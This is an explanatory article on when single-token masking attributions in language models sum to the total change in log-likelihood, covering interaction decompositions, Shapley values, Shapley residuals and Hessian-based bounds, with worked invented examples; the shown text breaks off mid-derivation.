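# Additivity of token attributions: when single-token masking effects sum to the total change in log-likelihood

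## Masking tokens and adding up their effects

Token attribution methods explain a language model's output by giving each token, or piece of the input, a number for how much it contributed. A common way to get this number is masking, which means hiding one token, running the model again, and recording how much the probability of the output changes. If the tokens acted independently, these individual changes would add up to the change from hiding all the tokens at once. In practice they often don't, sometimes by a wide margin. The problem of additivity is to determine when the changes add up and what accounts for the difference when they don't.

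### Tokens, probabilities and log-likelihoods

Language models operate on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons for not using words as the basic unit. Some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, don't put spaces between words. The number of distinct words also keeps growing with the amount of text, so any fixed list of words leaves some out, whereas fragments can be recombined to cover a new word.

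The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers learned during training. It uses the embeddings of all the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the prompt "So long and thanks for" with a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

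Attribution work mostly uses the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An outcome that is certain has a log-likelihood of 0, and less likely outcomes have more negative values. In the example, "all" has a log-likelihood of about −0.82 nats and "that" has one of about −2.5. Adding one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72.

The target token is the output token whose log-likelihood is to be explained, and the context tokens are the input tokens that receive attribution scores. Each context token has one numerical score for a given target token.

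### The total change and two kinds of single-token effect

Masking a token means replacing it with something that carries no information about it. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) mentions an embedding of zeros, an average embedding and a learned placeholder as possible replacements. The choice affects every number that follows. Applying the chosen masking scheme to every context token gives the all-masked baseline.

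Write $v(S)$ for the target's log-likelihood when the context tokens in the set $S$ are visible and the rest are masked, and $N$ for the set of all context tokens. The total change is

$$v(N) - v(\varnothing),$$

the log-likelihood with the full context minus the log-likelihood at the all-masked baseline.

"The effect of masking a single token" can mean two different things. The unmask-one effect starts from the all-masked baseline and restores token $i$ alone:

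$$v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

The mask-one effect starts from the full context and hides token $i$ alone:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, a survey that fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, give both formulas and call one "essentially the reverse" of the other. Several of the methods they cover remove one feature from the full set, while only one, used mainly for feature selection, adds a single feature to the empty set. Language-model work also tends to measure the effect of removal. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, aim to approximate the leave-one-out score, which is the mask-one effect applied to sentences or paragraphs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines a prompt token's importance as the log of the ratio between the response's probability with the token and without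 it, which is also the mask-one effect.

The sum of the single-token masking effects can be far from the total change in log-likelihood. Suppose the prompt is "the Golden Gate", the target is "Bridge", and each word is one token. Each of the three context tokens can be visible or masked, which gives eight combinations. The log-likelihoods in this example are invented.

| Visible context tokens | Log-likelihood of "Bridge" (nats, invented) |
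|---|---|
| none | −9.0 |
| the | −8.5 |
| Golden | −8.0 |
| Gate | −7.0 |
| the, Golden | −7.5 |
| the, Gate | −6.5 |
| Golden, Gate | −1.0 |
| the, Golden, Gate | −0.5 |

The total change is 8.5 nats, which raises the probability of "Bridge" from about 0.01% to about 61%. The single-token effects are as follows.

| Token | Unmask-one effect | Mask-one effect |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Golden | 1.0 | 6.0 |
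| Gate | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 13.5 |

Neither sum equals the total change of 8.5 nats. The additivity gap, meaning the total change minus the sum of the scores, is 5.0 nats for the unmask-one effects and −5.0 for the mask-one effects. Both gaps arise because "Golden" alone adds 1.0 and "Gate" alone adds 2.0, but the pair adds 8.0, so 5.0 nats appear only when both words are visible. The unmask-one effects omit this amount because each is measured with only one word visible. The mask-one effects count it twice because hiding either word removes it. "The" doesn't interact with the other two words, so its score is 0.5 under both methods.

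Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, warns that linear methods will underestimate tokens that matter together but not individually. The unmask-one column does underestimate these tokens, but the mask-one column overestimates them.

Redundant tokens reverse the pattern. Suppose a prompt names the same city twice, and (again with invented numbers) the target's log-likelihood is −9.0 with both mentions masked, −2.0 with either one visible and −1.5 with both visible. The total change is 7.5 nats. The unmask-one effects sum to 14.0, because revealing either mention alone raises the log-likelihood by 7.0. Masking just one mention lowers it by only 0.5, since the other is still visible, so the mask-one effects sum to 1.0. Looking only at the mask-one scores would therefore suggest that the city's name hardly mattered.

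Real models show the same behaviour, at least among their internal parts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, in a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. Switching off eleven heads one at a time changed the model's margin for the correct name by a total of 0.67, while switching off all eleven together changed it by 1.30. Some of the heads are backups whose effect depends on whether the primary heads are still working, so removing heads one at a time understates the backups' effect. The effects of eleven randomly chosen heads were roughly additive, which suggests that the shortfall comes from this redundancy and not from switching heads off in general.

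*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) separates the two readings as sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the share of the accuracy gained from the full context that remains when only the top-ranked segments are kept, and necessity is the share lost when those segments are removed. With Llama 3 8B and the ranking method TokenShapley, the top segment alone recovered 46% of the gain, but removing it lost only 6%. Whether a segment looks important can therefore depend on whether it is added to an empty context or removed from the full one. These figures measure accuracy for passages, not log-likelihood for tokens, so they do not give an additivity gap.

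### Targets of several tokens

Most answers run to more than one token. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model produces "Charles" and then, with "Charles" now part of its input, "Darwin". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_K \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y_k \mid \text{context}, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

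This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact for every such model, whatever its internal workings. Pramanik and colleagues use it to extend their method to longer targets by adding up each context token's scores across the target positions.

By the chain rule, an answer's log-likelihood is a sum over its target tokens, so the total change, the single-token effects and the additivity gap for the answer are each the sum of the corresponding quantities for those tokens. The rule doesn't imply that the effects of masking different context tokens add up. Gaps on different target tokens can also cancel. If the gap were 2 nats on "Charles" and −2 nats on "Darwin", the effects would look additive for the whole answer even though they weren't additive for either token.

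The earlier answer tokens also have to stay visible while the analyst masks the context, or the formula no longer describes the same answer. The log-likelihood of "Darwin" may then change very little when the question is masked, since "Charles" already strongly suggests it. Most of the total change can therefore fall on the answer's first token.

### Why the sum should match

A mask-one effect has a clear meaning on its own, as the number of nats by which the log-likelihood falls when one token is hidden, but it can't be read as a share of the total change. In the Golden Gate example, "Golden" scores 6.0 and "Gate" scores 7.0. These add up to 13.0, but the total change is only 8.5, so the two scores can't both be parts of it. Scores that sum to the total change can be read as shares of it.

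Such scores can also be added up to score a phrase or sentence without running the model again. Liu and colleagues use a version of this to save computation. Exact leave-one-out scoring takes one forward pass (one run of the model) for the full context and another for every piece of it, which takes a lot of computation when the context is long. Liu and colleagues instead score whole paragraphs first, keep the few that matter, and score sentences only inside those. On examples from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, the summed sentence scores correlated with the score for removing the whole paragraph at R = 0.97. That is good enough for deciding which paragraphs to keep, but it doesn't establish additivity, because the correlation would be just as high if every sum were half the paragraph's true effect.

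*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) converts token scores into sentence scores by averaging them instead of adding them. Averaging prevents long sentences from scoring higher just because they have more tokens, but the sentence score can no longer be read as a total effect in nats. In a twenty-token sentence, one decisive token contributes only a twentieth of its own score.

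The last advantage is that additivity is easy to test. Computing the total change takes two forward passes, one with the full context and one at the all-masked baseline, however many tokens there are. Anyone can then compare it with the sum of a method's scores. Methods whose scores always sum to the total change have a property researchers call completeness. Integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline input to the real one, has this property by construction, and Bau Lab's notes recommend comparing the sum with the total change as a routine sanity check.

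### Gradients, Hessians and the question itself

Calculus gives another way to look at the interaction between "Golden" and "Gate". The gradient lists the slopes of the log-likelihood, which measure how fast it rises as each number in each embedding increases. The Hessian is a square table of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes when any of the numbers changes.

Suppose two tokens, A and B, have embeddings of only two numbers each, $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$, and the log-likelihood, up to a constant, is

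$$f = 2a_1 + b_2 - a_2^2 + 3a_1b_1.$$

Its Hessian is

$$\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} 0 & 0 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 0 & 0 \\ \hline 3 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{array}\right).$$

The lines cut the table into blocks. The top-left block concerns A alone and the bottom-right block B alone. The other two are the off-diagonal blocks, which describe how the slope for one token depends on the other token's embedding. (They mirror each other, so they hold the same information.)

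Let the mask be all zeros and let every number be 1 when its token is visible. The total change is then $2 + 1 - 1 + 3 = 5$. Restoring A alone gives $2 - 1 = 1$, and restoring B alone gives 1. These sum to 2, leaving a gap of 3. The gap comes from the term $3a_1b_1$, the only source of nonzero entries in the off-diagonal blocks. The −2 in A's own block also makes the function nonlinear, but it doesn't add to the gap, because A's unmask-one effect already includes its contribution.

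For a real model with 4,096 numbers per embedding and an input of 512 tokens, the table would have about 4.4 trillion entries, so methods that use it have to work from estimates of selected parts.

In the HETA paper, published in April 2026, Pramanik and colleagues state that their scores sum approximately to the total change when the off-diagonal Hessian blocks are negligible. Their argument expands the log-likelihood around the all-masked baseline, so the condition concerns unmask-one effects most directly. The toy function has no terms above second order, so its blocks are the same at every point. For a language model's log-likelihood, the blocks may vary, and off-diagonal blocks that are close to zero at the baseline can grow large on the way to the full prompt.

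## The exact conditions for additivity over subsets of tokens

The table for "the Golden Gate" gives $v(S)$ for every subset $S$. Such a table is enough to determine everything about additivity, including exactly what makes up any gap, so we need no derivatives or knowledge of the model's architecture. Any result derived from it therefore holds for any model and any masking scheme that gives a single log-likelihood for each set of visible tokens.

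The main practical difficulty is the size of the table. Three tokens have 8 subsets, twenty have about a million, and a hundred have more than $10^{30}$.

Game theorists have studied such functions since the 1950s. In a cooperative game, $v(S)$ is the amount that a group $S$ of players can earn without the others. Here the players are tokens and the earnings are measured in nats. Game theorists also set $v(\varnothing) = 0$, which here means subtracting the baseline log-likelihood from every entry in the table. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) start from the case of two players, who interact positively if the pair is worth more than the sum of their individual worths and negatively if it is worth less. By this test, "Golden" and "Gate" interact positively, while two mentions of the same city interact negatively.

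### Splitting the log-likelihood into token interactions

The same comparison extends to sets of any size. Start with $m(\varnothing) = v(\varnothing)$, the log-likelihood at the all-masked baseline. For a single token, let $m(\{i\})$ be what the token adds to the baseline, which is its unmask-one effect. For a pair, let $m(\{i,j\})$ be whatever remains after subtracting the baseline and both single-token effects:

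$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

In general, $m(S)$ is the part of $v(S)$ that no smaller subset of $S$ accounts for. Because each $m(S)$ is a remainder, adding the pieces back together recovers the log-likelihood exactly:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

There is also a direct formula, which mathematicians call the Möbius transform:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

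where $|S|$ is the number of tokens in $S$. To check it, substitute it into the sum above and collect the terms for some smaller set $R$ that lacks $k$ of the tokens in $S$. The plus and minus signs on $v(R)$ add up to $(1-1)^k$, which is zero, so only $v(S)$ survives.

For "the Golden Gate", the single-token values are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and $m(\{\text{Golden}, \text{Gate}\})$ is 5.0. The values for the other two pairs and the triple are zero. Adding 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 5.0 to the baseline of −9.0 gives −0.5, the log-likelihood with all three words visible.

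Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces this decomposition to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953. Shapley showed that every game is a weighted sum of "unanimity games", each of which assigns 1 to any group containing all the members of some set $T$ and 0 to every other group. The weights are unique and equal $m(T)$. In 1959 John Harsanyi interpreted them as dividends that each group of players must share among its members, an idea that also appears in his *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). They are now called Harsanyi dividends. For sets of two or more tokens, the dividend is the token interaction.

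A zero interaction between two tokens doesn't always mean that they act independently in the full prompt. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use a toy scene classifier whose score for "study room" is

$$3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}},$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the object is visible and 0 if it is masked. With the book masked, the desk and the lamp contribute nothing, separately or together, so $m(\{\text{desk}, \text{lamp}\}) = 0$. With the book visible, the two together add 2 points that neither adds alone. The interaction exists, but it belongs to the set of three. Grabisch and Roubens deal with this by averaging a pair's surplus over the different sets of other players that might be present. Their Shapley interaction index for the desk and the lamp is 1, halfway between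 0 and 2. For additivity gaps, however, the unaveraged values $m(S)$ are the more convenient ones.

### Where the two gaps come from

The total change is the sum of $m(S)$ over every set except the empty one, and the unmask-one effect of token $i$ is $m(\{i\})$. Subtracting the second kind of quantity from the first leaves only the sets with at least two tokens:

$$\big[v(N) - v(\varnothing)\big] - \sum_{i}\big[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] = \sum_{|S| \ge 2} m(S).$$

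The additivity gap for unmask-one effects is therefore the sum of all the token interactions, each counted once.

Masking one token in the full context has a different result. An interaction needs all of its tokens, so hiding token $i$ removes every interaction that includes $i$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S).$$

Deng and colleagues prove this for occlusion, their name for mask-one scoring, and point out that the method gives the whole of an interaction to every token in it. An interaction among three tokens appears in three different scores. Adding up the scores therefore counts each $m(S)$ a total of $|S|$ times, when the total change includes it once. The excess is

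$$\sum_{i}\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\big] - \big[v(N) - v(\varnothing)\big] = \sum_{|S| \ge 2} (|S|-1)\,m(S).$$

In the study-room example, the total change is 5. The unmask-one effects are 3 for the book and 0 each for the desk and the lamp, so their sum is 2 less than the total, which is the size of the three-way interaction. The mask-one effects are 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and the lamp, so their sum is 9, which exceeds the total by 4, or twice the interaction.

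The factor $|S|-1$ makes mask-one sums much more sensitive than unmask-one sums to interactions among many tokens. If ten tokens jointly contribute one nat that disappears when any of them is hidden, the unmask-one sum is one nat too low and the mask-one sum is nine nats too high. Negative interactions reverse the signs of these errors. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the separate effects of the eleven attention heads summed to 0.63 less than their joint effect, so by the second formula the weighted sum of their interactions is −0.63.

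### When only pairs interact

If no set of three or more tokens has an interaction, the factor $|S|-1$ is always 1. The unmask-one sum then falls short of the total change by the same amount that the mask-one sum exceeds it (or the reverse, if the pair interactions are negative overall). Averaging the two effects for each token cancels these errors. For example, "Golden" has effects of 1.0 and 6.0, which average 3.5. "Gate" averages 4.5 and "the" stays at 0.5, so the three averages sum to 8.5, the total change.

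These averages are also Shapley values. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The Shapley value of token $i$ is the change in log-likelihood when $i$ is restored, averaged over all possible orders of restoring the tokens from the all-masked baseline.

The connection with interactions is easy to see from this procedure. An interaction $m(S)$ appears at the moment when the last token of $S$ comes back, so that token receives all of it. Each token in $S$ is equally likely to be the last, and so on average each receives an equal share:

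$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

Dehez credits Harsanyi with showing that dividing dividends equally gives the Shapley value. Each token in a pair therefore gets half of the pair's dividend. The average of the unmask-one and mask-one effects also contains half of every pair interaction, since the unmask-one effect includes none of it and the mask-one effect includes all of it.

With larger interactions, the simple average stops working. Its sum differs from the total change by

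$$\sum_{|S| \ge 2} \left(\frac{|S|}{2} - 1\right) m(S).$$

In this formula, pairs have a weight of zero, triples one half, and sets of four one. In the study-room example, the averages sum to 6 instead of 5. The Shapley values are $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ for the book and $\tfrac{2}{3}$ for each of the other two objects, which sum to 5. Computing Shapley values exactly requires the whole table, while the simple average requires only one single-token run and one leave-one-out run for each token.

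This smaller set of runs still allows a partial test for interactions among three or more tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, 202 runs give the total change and both kinds of single-token effect. If the unmask-one shortfall differs from the mask-one excess, at least one set of three or more tokens must interact. If they are equal, pairwise interactions alone could explain them, but this isn't proven, because larger interactions of opposite sign may have cancelled.

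### Redundant evidence and conjunctions

The two kinds of single-token effect differ most when either of two tokens is enough on its own, or when neither has any effect without the other. As an invented example, suppose the target's log-likelihood is −8 nats with both tokens masked and −2 nats with both visible, a total change of 6 nats.

| | Either token suffices | Both tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
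| Log-likelihood with A alone | −2 | −8 |
| Log-likelihood with B alone | −2 | −8 |
| Unmask-one effect of each token | 6 | 0 |
| Mask-one effect of each token | 0 | 6 |
| Interaction $m(\{A,B\})$ | −6 | 6 |
| Shapley value of each token | 3 | 3 |

If either token alone produces the context's full 6-nat increase in log-likelihood, masking one token changes nothing, so both mask-one effects are zero. If the increase requires both tokens, masking either one removes all of it, so each effect is 6 nats and the scores sum to 12.

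*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of each. In the review "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective can signal a negative opinion. In "It was raining cats and dogs outside", a model may recognise the idiom for heavy rain only when all four words of "raining cats and dogs" are present.

The mask-one excess grows with the length of the conjunction. If the complete four-word idiom adds 6 nats to the log-likelihood and any incomplete version adds nothing, each word has a mask-one effect of 6, and the effects sum to 24. Averaging them with the unmask-one effects, which are all zero, still gives a sum of 12. In the lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the same kind of game to explain why a group can't pay each member their full marginal contribution. Every member is essential,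 so each one's contribution equals the whole payoff.

Redundancy across many tokens is harder to describe with Harsanyi dividends. Suppose that ten tokens carry the same information and any one of them is enough to raise the log-likelihood by the full 6 nats. The unmask-one effects sum to 60 and the mask-one effects to 0. Every set of two or more tokens has a nonzero interaction, which makes 1,013 interactions, and their values alternate between −6 and 6 as the sets grow. The dividend of each larger set corrects the overcounting or undercounting left by the smaller ones.

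For this reason Zheng and colleagues also use OR interactions, which contribute their full effect as long as any of their tokens is visible. A single term of 6 nats then describes the ten redundant tokens. However, a model's output no longer has a unique decomposition. The method divides each output between AND and OR interactions, searching for the division that produces the fewest and smallest effects. This shortens the description but doesn't change the additivity gaps, which depend only on the table of log-likelihoods.

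### Matching the total and matching every subset

Both gap formulas add terms that can be positive or negative, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the tokens act independently. In another example with invented numbers, tokens A, B and C each have an unmask-one effect of 2 nats. A and B reinforce each other, with an interaction of 3 nats, while B and C overlap, with an interaction of −3 nats, and there are no other interactions. The two interactions cancel, so both gaps are zero.

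| Visible tokens | Actual change from baseline | Sum of unmask-one effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| A, B | 7 | 4 |
| A, C | 4 | 4 |
| B, C | 1 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 |

The unmask-one effects sum to the total change of 6 nats, as do the mask-one effects, which are 5 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. Checking only these sums would show no gap with either method. But C raises the log-likelihood by 2 nats when it is the only visible token and lowers it by 1 nat when A and B are already visible. Adding the unmask-one effects of B and C gives a predicted increase of 4 nats, but unmasking both increases the log-likelihood by only 1 nat.

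There are therefore two separate conditions. Sum-only additivity requires the scores to match the total change, and cancellation can bring this about. Subset additivity requires

$$v(S) - v(\varnothing) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N,$$

where $a_i$ is the score of token $i$. This holds only if every interaction is zero. Sets of one token force each $a_i$ to equal the unmask-one effect. Sets of two then leave no room for pair interactions, sets of three leave no room for triple interactions, and so on up to the full context. The argument applies to any scores at all, so Shapley values can't satisfy the condition either if some tokens interact, although they always sum to the total change.

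Game theorists call a game that meets the subset condition additive or inessential. Grabisch and Roubens prove that, under their measures of interaction, an additive game has zero interaction for every group of two or more players.

The difference between matching the total and matching every subset often gets little attention in the older literature. Dehez, for instance, calls a game essential when the full group earns strictly more than the sum of what its members earn alone, which compares only totals. But he assumes superadditivity, meaning that two groups with no members in common never earn less together than apart. Under that assumption, a surplus in any group carries over to the full group, so matching the total implies matching every subset. The log-likelihood of a text is not guaranteed to be superadditive, and two mentions of the same city are enough to break the property.

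Token scores whose sum matches only the total change can still serve as shares of that total. But we can add the scores of a phrase's tokens to predict the effect of that phrase alone only if the scores are additive over subsets.

### Shapley residuals

Real prompts are unlikely to be exactly additive, so it is useful to know how far a given prompt is from additivity. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of this distance for each input. The paper observed that very different models can have identical Shapley values. For example, if the variables are independent with mean zero, the functions $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ both give every variable a Shapley value of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). But in the second function, a small increase in $x_2$ from that input has twice the effect of a small increase in $x_1$.

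Each set of visible tokens can be treated as a corner of a hypercube. An edge connects two corners that differ by one token, and its label is the change in log-likelihood from restoring that token. For a chosen token $i$, Kumar and colleagues keep the labels on the edges that restore $i$ and set all the others to zero. If restoring $i$ always changes the log-likelihood by the same amount, each corner can be assigned a number so that the differences along the edges equal these labels. If the effect varies, no assignment matches exactly, so they find the closest one by least squares. The Shapley residual of $i$ is the list of differences, edge by edge, between the labels and this best fit.

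The best fit also gives the Shapley value of $i$, which is the fitted value at the full-context corner minus the fitted value at the all-masked corner. The residual is therefore the information the Shapley value leaves out. A token's residual is zero only if the token doesn't interact with any other, and all the residuals are zero only if the game is inessential. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the residual is zero for $x_1$ and nonzero for $x_2$ and $x_3$.

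With two tokens, the least-squares residual has four entries, each of size $|m(\{A,B\})|/4$, so its length (the square root of the sum of squares) is half the size of the interaction. For both the redundant pair and the conjunction in the earlier table, the length is 3. Two additive tokens worth 3 nats each would have the same Shapley values but a residual of 0. The length therefore distinguishes interacting tokens from independent ones, but distinguishing redundancy from conjunction requires the sign of the interaction.

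Kumar and colleagues also applied the method to a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. In one case, the average prediction was 0.24 with neither input known, 0.25 with only the hour known, 0.40 with only the light level known and 0.01 with both known. The light level raised the prediction by 0.16 on its own but lowered it by 0.24 once the hour was known. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which makes the light level look almost irrelevant. The interaction is −0.40, nearly twice the size of the total change of −0.23, and the residual has a length of 0.20. These values are probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for log-likelihoods.

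The way an analyst removes information can also create an interaction, even when the model is additive. Kumar and colleagues consider the linear function $x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the two variables have a correlation of $\alpha$. They replace a hidden variable with its expected value given the visible one, so revealing $x_1$ also gives information about $x_2$. The total change is 4, but the unmask-one effects are $1 + 3\alpha$ and $3 + \alpha$, so the two variables have an interaction of $-4\alpha$ and residuals of length $2\alpha$. With a fixed replacement value, the interaction would be zero. A prompt that is additive under one masking scheme therefore may not be additive under another.

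Kumar and colleagues extend residuals to groups by summing the residuals of the members. The sum is zero when the group doesn't interact with anything outside it. "Golden" and "Gate" form such a group because they interact only with each other. Masking them together has an effect of 8.0 nats, and masking "the" still has an effect of 0.5. These effects sum to the total change of 8.5 whether the analyst starts from the empty context or the full one.

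Grouping is also the only practical way to compute residuals for a long prompt. The exact calculation requires the log-likelihood of every subset. Kumar and colleagues put the limit at 20 to 30 variables, where the vectors have between a million and a billion entries. One could score a prompt of several hundred tokens by sentence, but the residuals would then not measure interactions between words in the same sentence.

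## Off-diagonal Hessian blocks and the size of the gap

A long prompt has too many token subsets to measure, but derivatives give a less certain estimate of its token interactions using less compute. We can approximate the interaction between two tokens by combining their off-diagonal Hessian block with the changes that masking makes to their embeddings. The accuracy of this approximation depends on how much the Hessian changes between the masked prompt and the full one.

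### Expanding around the all-masked baseline

Let $X_0$ be the embeddings at the all-masked baseline and $D_i$ the change in token $i$'s embedding when it is unmasked. If the mask is an embedding of zeros, $D_i$ is the token's own embedding. Let $D$ be all of these changes together, and let $g$ be the target's log-likelihood as a function of the embeddings, so that $g(X_0) = v(\varnothing)$ and $g(X_0 + D) = v(N)$. This notation covers masking schemes that replace embeddings, but not deletion, which changes the length of the prompt, or blocked attention, which changes the model's computation instead of its input.

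Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives at that point. For the total change it gives

$$g(X_0 + D) - g(X_0) = \sum_i \nabla_i^\top D_i + \tfrac12 \sum_i D_i^\top H_{ii} D_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j + \dots$$

Here $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to token $i$'s embedding, $H_{ii}$ is the Hessian's diagonal block for token $i$, and $H_{ij}$ is its off-diagonal block for tokens $i$ and $j$, all evaluated at the baseline. The dots stand for terms of third order and above. Each $D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j$ is a single number, the dot product of $D_i$ and $H_{ij} D_j$.

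The unmask-one effect of token $i$ has the same expansion with every other change set to zero:

$$g(X_0 + D_i) - g(X_0) = \nabla_i^\top D_i + \tfrac12 D_i^\top H_{ii} D_i + \dots$$

Adding these effects over all tokens reproduces the linear terms and the diagonal blocks exactly. Subtracting the sum from the total change therefore leaves

$$\text{gap} = \tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j + \text{third-order terms}.$$

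The sum includes each pair twice, as $(i,j)$ and as $(j,i)$, so the factor of one half leaves one copy of $D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j$ per pair. In the earlier function $2a_1 + b_2 - a_2^2 + 3a_1b_1$, both embedding changes are $(1,1)$ and the pair term is 3, which is the whole gap.

The same cancellation happens at every order, because any term that contains only $D_i$ is part of token $i$'s own effect. *Clustering based Multiple Anchors High-Dimensional Model Representation* (2023), a paper on approximating functions of many variables, states that in general a variable's individual part is the sum of all Taylor terms that contain only that variable, and a pair's part is the sum of all terms that contain both variables and no others. For tokens, the pair's part is the interaction $m(\{i,j\})$, and $D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j$ is the leading term in its series. An interaction among three tokens has no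 second-order term at the baseline.

### Expanding around the full context

Mask-one effects start from the full context, so the natural place to expand is $X = X_0 + D$. Masking is now a step of $-D$, which reverses the sign of the linear terms but not of the quadratic ones. Writing $H'$ for the Hessian and $\nabla'$ for the gradient at the full context,

$$g(X) - g(X - D) = \sum_i \nabla_i'^\top D_i - \tfrac12 \sum_i D_i^\top H'_{ii} D_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} D_i^\top H'_{ij} D_j + \dots$$

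The mask-one effect of token $i$ is $\nabla_i'^\top D_i - \tfrac12 D_i^\top H'_{ii} D_i + \dots$, and subtracting these effects from the total change gives

$$\text{gap} = -\tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} D_i^\top H'_{ij} D_j + \text{third-order terms}.$$

The sign has flipped. If the Hessian is constant, then $H' = H$ and the two gaps are equal in size and opposite in sign, as they were when only pairs of tokens interacted.

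With larger interactions, the two expansions can give very different estimates. In the study-room example, the score was $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$. Suppose each $x$ can take any value between 0 and 1. At the baseline, every second derivative is zero, so the objects appear not to interact and the estimated unmask-one gap is 0, but the actual gap is 2. At the full input, each of the three pairs has a cross-derivative of 2, so the estimated mask-one gap is −6, which overestimates the size of the actual gap by half. Adding the third-order term, which is 2, gives the actual gap of −4.

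### A bound on the gap

The size of a pair term depends on the lengths of the two embedding changes and on the strength of the block between them. Let $\|H_{ij}\|$ be the operator norm of the block, meaning the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$|D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j| \le \|D_i\|\,\|H_{ij} D_j\| \le \|D_i\|\,\|H_{ij}\|\,\|D_j\|.$$

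Summing over pairs gives

$$|\text{gap}| \le \tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} \|D_i\|\,\|H_{ij}\|\,\|D_j\| + \text{third-order terms}.$$

Pramanik and colleagues state a bound of this form for HETA's scores, which quantifies their condition that the off-diagonal blocks be negligible.

The bound is often much larger than the gap, partly because it has to hold even when the embedding changes point in the worst possible directions. In the function with the term $3a_1b_1$, the block has norm 3 and both changes have length $\sqrt2$, so the bound is 6 and the gap is 3. The bound can be far looser with realistic embeddings. If a block responds to only one direction in each of two 4,096-dimensional embeddings, and the changes point in random directions, the pair term is typically about 1/4,096 of its bound.

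The bound is looser still when interactions cancel, because it adds the sizes of the second-order terms and ignores their signs. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, interactions of 3 and −3 nats left no gap. If these were the second-order terms, the bound would be at least 6 nats.

This also makes a small bound more informative than a small gap. To second order, the gap for any subset of tokens is the sum of the pair terms within that subset, so it can't exceed the bound for the whole prompt. If the bound is 0.1 nats and the third-order terms are small, adding unmask-one effects is accurate to about 0.1 nats for every phrase in the prompt.

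### The exact interaction of a pair

The argument so far relies on the third-order terms being small, which is not guaranteed. An exact formula avoids these terms by using the Hessian at every point between the masked and unmasked inputs, instead of at a single point.

Give each token a dial $t_i$ that runs from 0 (masked) to 1 (visible), and let

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = g\Big(X_0 + \sum_i t_i D_i\Big).$$

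*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses the same technique for a language model's internal components. The technique reduces each 4,096-by-4,096 block to one number, the cross-derivative of $F$ with respect to $t_i$ and $t_j$, which equals $D_i^\top H_{ij} D_j$. Nothing else in the block matters for masking along these directions.

Now keep all the other tokens masked and turn only the dials for $i$ and $j$. Integrating the cross-derivative over $t_i$ gives the slope along $t_j$ with token $i$ visible, minus the same slope with token $i$ masked. Integrating again over $t_j$ gives the effect of unmasking $j$ with $i$ visible, minus its effect with $i$ masked. That difference is the pair's interaction:

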